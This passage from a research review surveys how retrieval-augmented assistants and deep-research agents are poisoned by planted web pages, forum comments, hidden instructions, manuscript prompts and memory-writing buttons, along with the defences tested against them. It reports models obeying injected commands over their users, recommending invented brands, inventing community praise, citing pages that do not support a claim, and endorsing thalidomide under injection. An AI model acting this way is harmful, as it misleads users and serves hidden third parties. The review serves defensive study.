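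With one malicious passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct for about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. These guarantees hold even against an attacker who knows the defence in full. In their tests on the short-answer questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% to 15% of the time with the defence and 37% to 80% without it. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence. With five malicious passages in ten, they could not guarantee a correct answer to any question.

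Quan and colleagues compared the defences under the same conditions, again with one PoisonedRAG text among ten documents. The table shows the range of success rates across their three models.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38–40% | 51–61% | 32–34% |
| TrustRAG | 9–18% | 17–24% | 8–20% |
| RobustRAG | 6–18% | 23–34% | 3–13% |
| RAGSentinel | 3–6% | 6–11% | 5–9% |

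RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, probably because those questions need facts from more than one article, and a model that reads each passage alone can't combine them. Even with no attack, RobustRAG answered only 55% to 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 71% to 76% for the undefended system.

RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues' own method, feeds the question and each document to a separate small model, measures how the document shifts that model's internal state, and removes documents that shift it in an unusual direction. It too can reduce accuracy. With LLaMA-3.1-8B and no attack, it lowered the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 76% to 61%. It also depends on most of the retrieved documents being unpoisoned. When four or five of the ten were poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

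### Ranking by credibility

Counting gives every passage equal weight. If a system instead weighted passages by accurate credibility scores for their sources, two good passages could outweigh three bad ones, which would protect the answer about the obscure water filter. However, such scores are hard to obtain.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, measured how much depends on this. Their system breaks documents into small statements, each linking a subject to an object, and a language model scores each statement from 0 to 10 for credibility. The system then ranks the statements by

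reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. It links the best statements into chains of reasoning and answers from those. Jiang and colleagues added one false document per question and ran the system twice, once with ideal credibility scores and once with scores that a model had estimated. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers with Llama3-8B, for the version of ReliableRAG that did better with estimated scores. All three sets contain questions that need several facts.

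| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, estimated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |

With ideal scores, ReliableRAG beat even an ordinary system given no false document. Some of that gain must come from the chains of reasoning, since good credibility scores alone could only undo the damage. Replacing the ideal scores with estimated ones lowered its performance by 10 to 16 percentage points. CrAM, an earlier method that reduces a model's attention to documents with low scores, fell even further on HotpotQA, from 50.8% to 33.4%.

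Using estimated scores is still much better than having no defence. On HotpotQA, leaving out low-scoring documents gave 38.6%, nearly as good as the full system. Only the results with estimated scores resemble real use, because a developer who had ideal scores would already know which documents were false. The scoring model assesses whether a statement seems true, and it has little basis for doing so when the claim concerns something absent from its training data.

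The type of a source is easier to score than the truth of a statement. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type a fixed weight, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by the weight for its source type. A forum post with a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.32, below a government page with a similarity of 0.40, which scores 0.36.

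They tried this weighting on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which made false medical claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of poisoned ones fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 places out of 50 to 14). The poisoned share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The researchers suggest that in those two cases the weighting pushed down honest documents of low rank, such as blogs, and left room for poisoned ones. With only ten questions, the overall drop could easily be chance.

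The test also favoured the defence, because every poisoned document was correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. If the forum post in the example had a peer-reviewed label, it would score 0.76 and rank well above the government page. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested poisoned documents with falsely elevated labels, and the weighting was less effective at keeping them out. Developers who rank by source therefore need to control who assigns the labels.

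## Laboratory studies of polluted web pages

An attacker can publish a web page but cannot make a search engine return it. In most laboratory studies, researchers bypass this obstacle. They save real search results, alter one or more of the pages, and measure how the model's answer changes.

### How edits to a page affect its use

Website owners also want AI systems to use their pages, and the first experiments of this kind were designed to help them. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization". They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each test question and had it write an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways. The researchers measured what share of the answer cited that page, giving less weight to later sentences.

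An unaltered page averaged a 19.3% share of the answer. Adding references raised its share to 24.6%, adding statistics to 25.2% and adding quotations to 27.2%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, and repeating the question's keywords lowered it to 17.7%. The test did not require the additions to be true. In one example, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of a 70% rise in the use of robots to an article about work, and the page's share of the answer rose by 65.5%.

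The features that make a page look well evidenced to a reader can therefore also get a model to use it, and they can be fabricated for that purpose. Later research supports this only in part. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found that figures, definitions and references often help, but that a page's relevance to the question and its position among the results matter more reliably. In one study Martinez describes, models given conflicting pages favoured those that addressed the question directly, often over those with scientific references. In another, only three of 54 combinations of editing method and subject area produced a significant gain, none of them for question answering.

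The gains in the original experiment also apply only to pages the model has already received. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes giving the model a fixed set of pages as the standard way to compare GEO methods. The studies of deliberate pollution mostly use the same design.

### An invented brand in real search results

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested whether models would recommend products that don't exist. They built their benchmark, FORGE, after Chinese television exposed a trade in fake reviews aimed at AI assistants. It covers 225 kinds of product and service in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one, they searched the web in Chinese for five recommendations and saved the first ten usable pages. They then replaced the main brand on the top three pages with an invented one, such as "Lange" for phones,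 and changed nothing else. The invented brand therefore appeared with a real product's reviews, on a page that kept its original address and place in the search results.

Twelve models read the ten pages and made their recommendations. Luo and Chen counted an answer as fooled if it named the invented brand. Of the 1,154 fooled answers, 99% recommended the brand in their numbered list, and 57% put it first. In 275 tests with the unaltered pages, the models never named an invented brand.

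The table shows the fooled rates with three altered pages. The last column gives the rates when Luo and Chen also told the models to distrust unfamiliar brands. Closed models are available only through their makers' services, while anyone can download an open-weights model.

| Model | Type | Fooled rate | With sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 21% | 51% |
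| o4-mini | Closed | 28% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weights | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weights | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open-weights | 46% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weights | 52% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Open-weights | 73% | 72% |
| Ministral-3R | Open-weights | 74% | 73% |

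The rates range from 13.3% to 73.8% and average 43%. More capable models were not consistently safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The newer leading models of late 2026 may do better, but the table gives no reason to expect that capability alone will protect them.

Few attackers could change a brand name throughout somebody else's page, so Luo and Chen also tried adding a short promotional paragraph to each of the top three pages, which is closer to what a forum member could do, and replacing each page with an invented review. On a smaller set of 75 products, the added paragraph fooled the models 25% of the time on average, the swapped brand name 38%, and the invented review 78%. The rates differed widely between models. For example, the added paragraph never worked on GPT-5.4 but worked 68% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

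### Rank, brand knowledge and reasoning

The "one polluted page" of the title comes from a narrower test of only the six open-weights models on 45 digital products. When Luo and Chen altered only the first search result, the fooled rate ranged from 2% to 27%, depending on the model. When they altered a single page from second to tenth place, the average rate fell to between 1% and 4%. One page might do more damage outside digital products, because digital products made up the three categories in which models were fooled least often in the main test.

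The top result matters most, and in 52% of the searches it was a page of user-generated content, which outsiders can add to. That share was about twice as high as at any lower rank.

Models were harder to fool about products whose real brands they knew well. The average fooled rate was 23% for phones and computers, 60% for food supplements and 82% for restaurants. To measure brand knowledge, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weights models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and compared the answers of each pair of models:

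agreement = (brands that both models named) / (brands that either model named)

If two models each name five brands and three are the same, they name seven different brands in total, so their agreement is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with higher agreement had lower fooled rates (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). An English version of the test, with ten products in each of three categories, gave fooled rates in the same order: 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. A model can compare an unfamiliar phone brand with the leading brands it has already learned, but for a restaurant it has little information besides the pages.

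Luo and Chen found that two small models were fooled less often with their reasoning switched off. The fooled rate fell from 57% to 39% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 80% to 72% for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The size of the effect is uncertain, because both models' rates with reasoning on were 7 to 11 points higher in this test than in the main test on the same products.

Long reasoning, however, was associated with resistance. When an open-weights model mentioned the invented brand but did not recommend it, its reasoning typically ran to about 8,000 characters, compared with about 1,400 when it was fooled. Brief reasoning may lead a model to engage with the evidence without examining it. Or models may simply write more once they have noticed a conflict.

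### Praise that appeared on no page

Some fooled answers supported the invented brand with claims that did not appear on the altered pages. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 described the invented brand Langyu as "frequently recommended" in technical communities such as the Chinese forum V2EX, and said it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that review sites and user forums often named it as a first choice. Across the benchmark, phrases suggesting popularity or community approval were 1.5 to 11 times as common in fooled answers as in the others.

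This makes the attacker's job easier, since a model can turn a bare brand name into a product with a following. Checking whether the cited page supports the claim would catch the invented community discussion, though the brand name itself would pass. FORGE did not ask for citations, so it cannot show how often a model would have cited a source for such praise.

### Defences tested on FORGE

The sceptical instruction told models to rank unfamiliar brands lower, or leave them out, unless several independent sources backed them. It raised the average fooled rate by 10.5 percentage points. Nearly all the harm was to the closed models, whose rate rose by 24 points on average, while the rate for open-weights models fell by about 3 points.

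Luo and Chen argue that the instruction makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have passed over. The wording may also have favoured the invented brand directly. That brand appeared on three of the ten pages, whereas about half of the real brands that the models recommended appeared on fewer than three. A model that counted pages would have treated the invented brand as well supported. The agreement among the three pages was copied rather than independent, but nothing in the text revealed that.

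Two filters removed recommendations after the model had made them. One kept only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages. It caught the fake 90% of the time but also discarded 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations, depending on the model. It worked because the researchers had altered only three pages, and an attacker with a fourth would get past it. The other filter kept only brands that the model had also named without reading any pages, so searching the web could not add new ones. It removed 95% of the fakes and 62% to 79% of the legitimate recommendations.

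Reordering the pages did less harm and less good. Luo and Chen put edited publications and brands' own sites first, shops and unclassified sites next, and user-generated content last. Across the six open-weights models, the fooled rate fell by about a sixth, from 50.4% to 42.1%. The reordering fixed 219 answers but spoiled 106 others, probably because the researchers had altered the top three pages regardless of type, and some of those were edited publications that moved up. The method might work better against an attacker who can write only to forums.

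### Editable pages that agents keep finding

An attacker who adds text to a page that already ranks well doesn't have to get a new page noticed. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech, examines this approach. Different searches on a topic often return the same pages, so the attack can work even though an outsider can't predict the wording of a deep-research agent's searches.

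The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, most of it from Reddit. On at least 10 of the topics, each agent retrieved at least one such page repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can find these pages by running searches on the topic, without knowing exactly what a user will ask.

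Zhang and colleagues call their attack WARP. To avoid posting anything on the live web, they placed software between the agents and the search engine. The software changed the results only when they included a chosen page, adding about 13 words promoting an invented business to that page's short summary.

In one test, researchers asked Co-STORM where to find the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas. With no attack, it recommended real restaurants such as Matt's El Rancho and Suerte. The researchers then made up a restaurant, Sol Azteca, and added a sentence praising it to the summary of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The new report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican cuisine and cited the thread. In a real attack, a reader who followed that citation could find the planted comment among genuine ones.

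OmniThink's report on the same question contained a different error. It described Sol Azteca as a local favourite but cited the websites of Suerte and Matt's El Rancho, neither of which mentioned Sol Azteca. This was a displaced citation, although nobody had tried to cause one.

### Rates before and after retrieval

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented business, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered page. The table lists the figures for one altered page per topic separately.

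| Measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the page, all runs | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the business, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report cited the page, if returned | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Report named the business, if returned | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The overall rate of naming the business is the product of two others:

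P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, if page returned)

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%. The rates for citing the page are higher because a report can cite a Reddit thread for something else and leave out the planted business.

Short summaries favour the attacker because the 13 planted words appear beside only about 25 genuine ones. In practice, the search engine decides which words to show. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. They altered three pages per topic, and the planted words made up no more than 4% of the retrieved text. The agents' reports named the business in 30% to 53% of the runs that returned an altered page, and in 18% to 31% of all runs.

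Results also varied by topic. When the search returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. These figures are rough because each topic had only 11 to 33 questions.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a better model might be less likely to rely on a lone comment. The model should matter less to how often the same pages are retrieved, since that depends largely on the search engine. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents, but they examined those agents' citations. User-generated content accounted for 12% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 out of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research. At least one large provider's agent can evidently write long reports while citing almost no such pages,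 although it may still have read some.

### Medical supplements

The attack had little opportunity with general questions about supplements for weight loss or building muscle. Few user-generated pages came up repeatedly, probably because health websites dominate the results. After forum moderators reported real attempts to plant advice about supplements, Zhang and colleagues tested more obscure compounds, for which authoritative evidence is scarce. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts and planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist.

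The search returned an altered page for 99 of the questions, and 46 of the reports, or 10% of the total, named the compound. The rate was low mainly because the questions were so varied that the search returned the altered pages less often. When it did return one, 46% of the reports named the compound, about the same rate as for the invented businesses with the same agent.

One of the reports shows how a planted comment can appear to be supported by genuine evidence. Without the attack, the agent reported that 19% of a real drug's users had not found it effective. After the attack, it added that some of those people had switched to the invented compound and got better results. The planted comment described one person's experience and had no connection with the 19%.

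### What it costs to exclude user-generated content

An operator could block Reddit, Wikipedia and similar sites altogether. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by excluding eight platforms. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent did not search for replacements. The reports' average score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26, and the variety of sources fell by about 3%.

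The researchers say that blocking degrades quality, but the loss they measured is very small. They point out that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and may not capture the value of first-hand experience. That objection is fair, because someone trying to cancel a broadband contract may learn more from other customers than from the company. A test with human readers could show how much they would lose without those accounts. Even with blocking, the attacker could still publish elsewhere, including on small forums that are not on the blocklist.

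The planted text was hard to detect. Its perplexity was slightly lower than genuine posts' perplexity, so a perplexity filter would remove genuine posts first. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. A report with the planted business was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another.

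### Promoting a real business

Most people with a motive to pollute the web have something real to sell. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing one page could move a real restaurant, hotel or tour operator to first place in a model's recommendations. They tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, on four questions and kept the other retrieved pages the same. Another model proposed an edit, then revised it up to 20 times based on how the recommendations changed.

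The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials with edited pages, but in none of 160 runs with the unaltered pages. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, so the 50% success rate applies to an attacker who can test edits beforehand. Most of the successful edits kept working when Caville and colleagues ran each one ten more times, with the business coming first in 94% of runs with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

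Claims about the business worked better than instructions to the model. In tests of the full set of methods, visible claims that the business ranked first, such as an invented list of the best restaurants, succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions to recommend it succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes identified the instructions as attempted manipulation and named the page they came from, but neither model consistently identified false claims.

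In the paper's detailed example, a tour operator's page began with general praise, and Sonnet gave the business only an honourable mention. Sonnet had justified its other choices with review scores and counts, so the attacking model added an invented ranking of the same kind, with a score of 4.9 out of 5 from 1,057 reviews. The business rose to second place and later to first. Sonnet wrote that the operator was "claiming to be" top-ranked when it placed the business second, but stated the ranking as a fact when it placed it first. This is a single case, but it fits the early GEO results, in which specific figures helped a page more than a confident tone did.

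### From a saved page to a real decision

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't test whether a planted page would appear in the search results. FORGE and SIREN guarantee its presence, and Caville and colleagues say that replaying saved pages is not equivalent to a live search. The difference can be large. If, hypothetically, a planted page reached the top of the results for one question in 20, and the model then repeated its claim 27% of the time, the page would affect 0.05 × 0.27, or about 1.4%, of the answers.

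Edits that make a model more likely to use a page can also make that page harder to find. Martinez describes a test on 171,003 documents that included the search stage. Rewriting the main text of pages for AI systems reduced their presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. According to *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), the pages that ChatGPT considers vary substantially when somebody repeats a question, and it doesn't cite every page it retrieves.

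WARP comes closer to real conditions because the search engine has to return the page on its own, but the software added the planted text instantly. A real comment would have to survive moderation, be indexed by the search engine, and either appear in the summary or reach an agent that reads the full page. Zhang and colleagues tested none of these steps.

The experiments also did not involve people making a choice. The Sol Azteca restaurant and the Lange phone do not exist, and anyone who looked for them could find that out. A dishonest seller with a real product would not be exposed this way, though one line in a list of five may sway fewer people than the sales talk in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment.

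Martinez found little evidence about what people do after reading such answers. In one study, a website edited some of its pages for AI systems, and its visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold. Visits to the unedited pages had already grown 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this, the analysts estimated that the edits had raised visits 1.8-fold, but a check using a made-up start date could not rule out chance.

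## Studies of hidden instructions in retrieved text

In most of these web experiments, the altered pages made false claims, but a page can also contain instructions addressed to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the model's rules, whereas here the user is the victim. The user usually never sees the instructions, which may be in white text, tiny print or a comment in the page's code.

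### Why a model can mistake text for an order

A RAG system puts the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages into one sequence of tokens. As the model processes a token i, it calculates how much attention to pay to each earlier token j, starting from a score:

a(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the model computes for the two tokens. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need* that the formula has no term for who wrote token j. The model has to infer this from clues in the text, such as a heading above the search results. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and an instruction on a web page can look just like one from the user. Greshake and colleagues compare a model reading untrusted pages to a computer running a stranger's code.

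Suppose the maker of the bad water filter is considering publishing two dishonest pages. One tells AI assistants to recommend the filter, and the other reports that the filter removed 99% of the lead in a test that never took place.

The first page includes an instruction where the assistant should find only data. Web pages have no authority over the assistant, so a model that can identify the sentence's source can ignore it without any knowledge of filters. The second page presents its sentence as a fact, which assistants are supposed to take from web pages. Identifying the source doesn't distinguish this sentence from the genuine laboratory report, which also came from a web page.

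The two pages can also affect citations differently. A model that obeys the order still has to give the homeowner a reason, and if it invents one, the cited page won't support it. If the model instead repeats the other page's invented test result, the citation will pass a check for support, because the result does appear on that page.

### What an injection can change in an answer

Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. To keep the attacks off the public web, they put instructions in the code of pages stored on their own computers, then opened the pages in a browser whose chat sidebar could read them.

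An injection can change which option the assistant recommends. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a hypothetical apartment listing with hidden text that makes an assistant recommend that apartment regardless of what the user asked for. Injections can also change an answer's slant. Greshake and colleagues injected a description of a conservative or liberal user and told Bing Chat to agree with that person. Its answers then leaned the same way on political subjects the injection had not mentioned.

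Another injection told Bing Chat not to use The New York Times. When asked for the news, the chatbot showed a link to the newspaper but left the paper out of its summary. When asked about the newspaper, it said the paper had lost its credibility. In one session it supported this claim by citing an irrelevant article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge.

Checking whether the article supported the claim would have exposed that citation, but omissions are harder to catch. If an injection makes an assistant leave out the only page that reports a filter's failures, the remaining citations may all be correct.

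These were demonstrations on an early chatbot, and Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. But they noted that their injections often worked on the first attempt, even when they contained spelling mistakes.

### Hidden prompts for AI peer reviewers

Some peer reviewers give papers to a language model, and the papers' authors control what it reads. In July 2025, reporters from Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) with hidden text meant for such models, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the same preprint site within a week and found 18. Ten contained requests only for a positive review, three only for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three had an outline for the model to follow, with four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses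 to mention.

Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user asked the model for critical comments. Lin gives no evidence that the prompts changed a real decision about any of the 18 papers.

One defence of the practice was that the prompts were traps for lazy reviewers who used AI. Lin replies that an honest trap would ask for something useless to the author, whereas these prompts asked for praise. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later set a trap closer to Lin's description. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that they hid instructions in submitted papers to make models use telltale phrases in their reviews. The article describes the method as effective, which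 suggests that at least some reviewers' tools still follow hidden instructions.

### Injected medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated patients who consulted three small commercial models in 12 medical scenarios. In each conversation, software altered the patient's third message before the model received it. Some alterations used the patient's circumstances to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others added made-up guidelines or meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) in favour of more dangerous treatments.

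The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 altered conversations and in 4 of 108 unaltered ones. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, they still gave it in 75 of the altered conversations.

The researchers then tested three leading models of late 2025 on a single case, a pregnant woman with nausea. The injection promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the injection.

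These rates don't apply to retrieved text. The injection was in the patient's own message, as if a malicious browser extension had inserted it, and models are supposed to do what their users ask. The study also cannot show how much the made-up evidence contributed, because Lee and colleagues used it only in the most dangerous scenarios and never compared the two kinds of alteration in the same scenario.

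### Companies that ask to be remembered

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to these notes through website buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, in some cases specifically for citations.

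Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making such buttons was already available.

A stored note could influence recommendations weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button, and the citations wouldn't reveal the note. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust comments strangers left there.

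Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the note or changed a recommendation because of it. The company says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in its own Copilot. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had shown with a mock assistant that an injection saved in its memory could survive a reset and take effect again when the assistant read its notes.

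Clicking one of these buttons sends its request to the assistant as the user's own message rather than as retrieved text. A defence that gives more authority to user messages than to web pages therefore has no basis for rejecting the request.

### Ranking instructions by origin

Several defences try to make models treat text according to where it came from. Developers can train models to do this directly. OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy research aims to have models distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. In a typical training example, a document contains a stray command, and the correct response completes the user's task and ignores the command.

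Operators can also mark untrusted text by putting delimiters around it or adding a reminder to ignore any commands inside. This needs no training, but it works only if the model follows the marks.

Zhang, Huang and Gu compared these approaches with a redesigned model that receives the origin of each token as a separate signal. The table shows how often injections succeeded against Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, on four sets of tests. SecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected commands.

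| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Reminder to ignore commands | 30.9% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Origin labels | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the redesigned model, the application gives each token a label r: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's text and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted outside material. The attention score then gains a term that depends on the labels of both tokens:

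a(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

Training starts with B at zero for most pairs, but strongly negative when the user's text or the model's own output attends to untrusted material. For example, two tokens with equal scores would each get half of the attention without B. If one is untrusted and B is −5 (an illustrative value), its share falls to e^−5 / (1 + e^−5), or about 0.7%.

Rewording an injection doesn't change its label. Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks that used full access to the model's internals to optimise the injected text. These succeeded less than 2% of the time against the defended model, compared with about half the time against the undefended one.

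The design suppresses everything labelled 3, including accurate information, a weakness Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their training examples avoided this problem because only the injected sentence was labelled 3, while the surrounding text was treated as trusted. In a real application, the injected sentence wouldn't be marked in advance, so the whole page would have to get one label. If the homeowner's assistant labelled all web pages 3, it would largely suppress the genuine laboratory report along with the filter maker's instructions, but labelling them 2 would let the instructions through.

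The redesigned Llama model did about as well as the original on a test of general usefulness, but the test used ordinary requests and did not measure how well the model used retrieved pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate labels for trusted and untrusted documents, so someone must first decide which documents to trust.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal states can clearly show that it has read an injection, even when it follows the injected instructions. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open-weights models, the largest of which was Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The models worked as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, where some of the material they read contained injections.

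Before generating a response, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Dong and colleagues trained a simple probe that takes a weighted sum of one such list:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that z is high when the latest material contains an injection. The researchers tested the probe on kinds of attack and task that were absent from its training data. Given one case with an injection and one without, it scored the injected case higher 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. These figures slightly overstate the probe's performance because the researchers chose the best layer of each model using the same test data.

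The signal often did not affect what the model did. In a set of difficult trials, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task 47% of the time. Dong and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning at 634 points where the probe had detected an injection, and found two main failures. In some cases the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in others it did but the model went ahead anyway.

The researchers then had software insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and both models did ordinary tasks about as well as before. Inserting the warning every time was about as effective against attacks, but it cut Qwen3-8B's success on ordinary tasks from 66% to 54%.

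So the information is there, and prompting the model to use it makes a large difference, at least for an agent's actions. This study did not test whether the signal affects a written recommendation with citations. The signal may also be specific to instructions. Dong and colleagues compared the probe's scores with 128 possible descriptions of what it detects, and for two of the models the best match was that the retrieved material contained a directive about how to respond. A false test result contains no directive, so it may not produce the signal.

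### Success rates and the number of attempts

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on the task, any safeguards added around the model, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Some of the table's figures come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), as reported by the technology news site VentureBeat. The others come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers an August 2026 update.

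| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no added safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
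| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Material that agents read | 1 | 3.8% |

The two companies used different tests, so readers can't use the table to rank their models. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks in one part of the product. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model had the best result of any model so far on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In Dong and colleagues' independent tests, an average of 1.6% of attacks succeeded against the three most resistant open-weights models, and 13.6% against the other five.

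The 200-attempt figures show that some situations are much safer than others. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)^200

which is almost exactly 100%. The observed rate was 78.6%, so in about a fifth of the cases the model resisted every time.

An attacker who plants a page gets another attempt each time an assistant reads it, without doing any more work. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a page that assistants read for 10,000 questions would affect about 50 answers. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

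### False claims that contain no instruction

A common objection to these defences is that they would not stop poisoned sources even if they worked perfectly. An assistant that ignored every instruction on the filter maker's page would still read the made-up test results. Zhang and colleagues' formal goal allows for this, because it forbids outside text from influencing the answer as an instruction but not in other ways.

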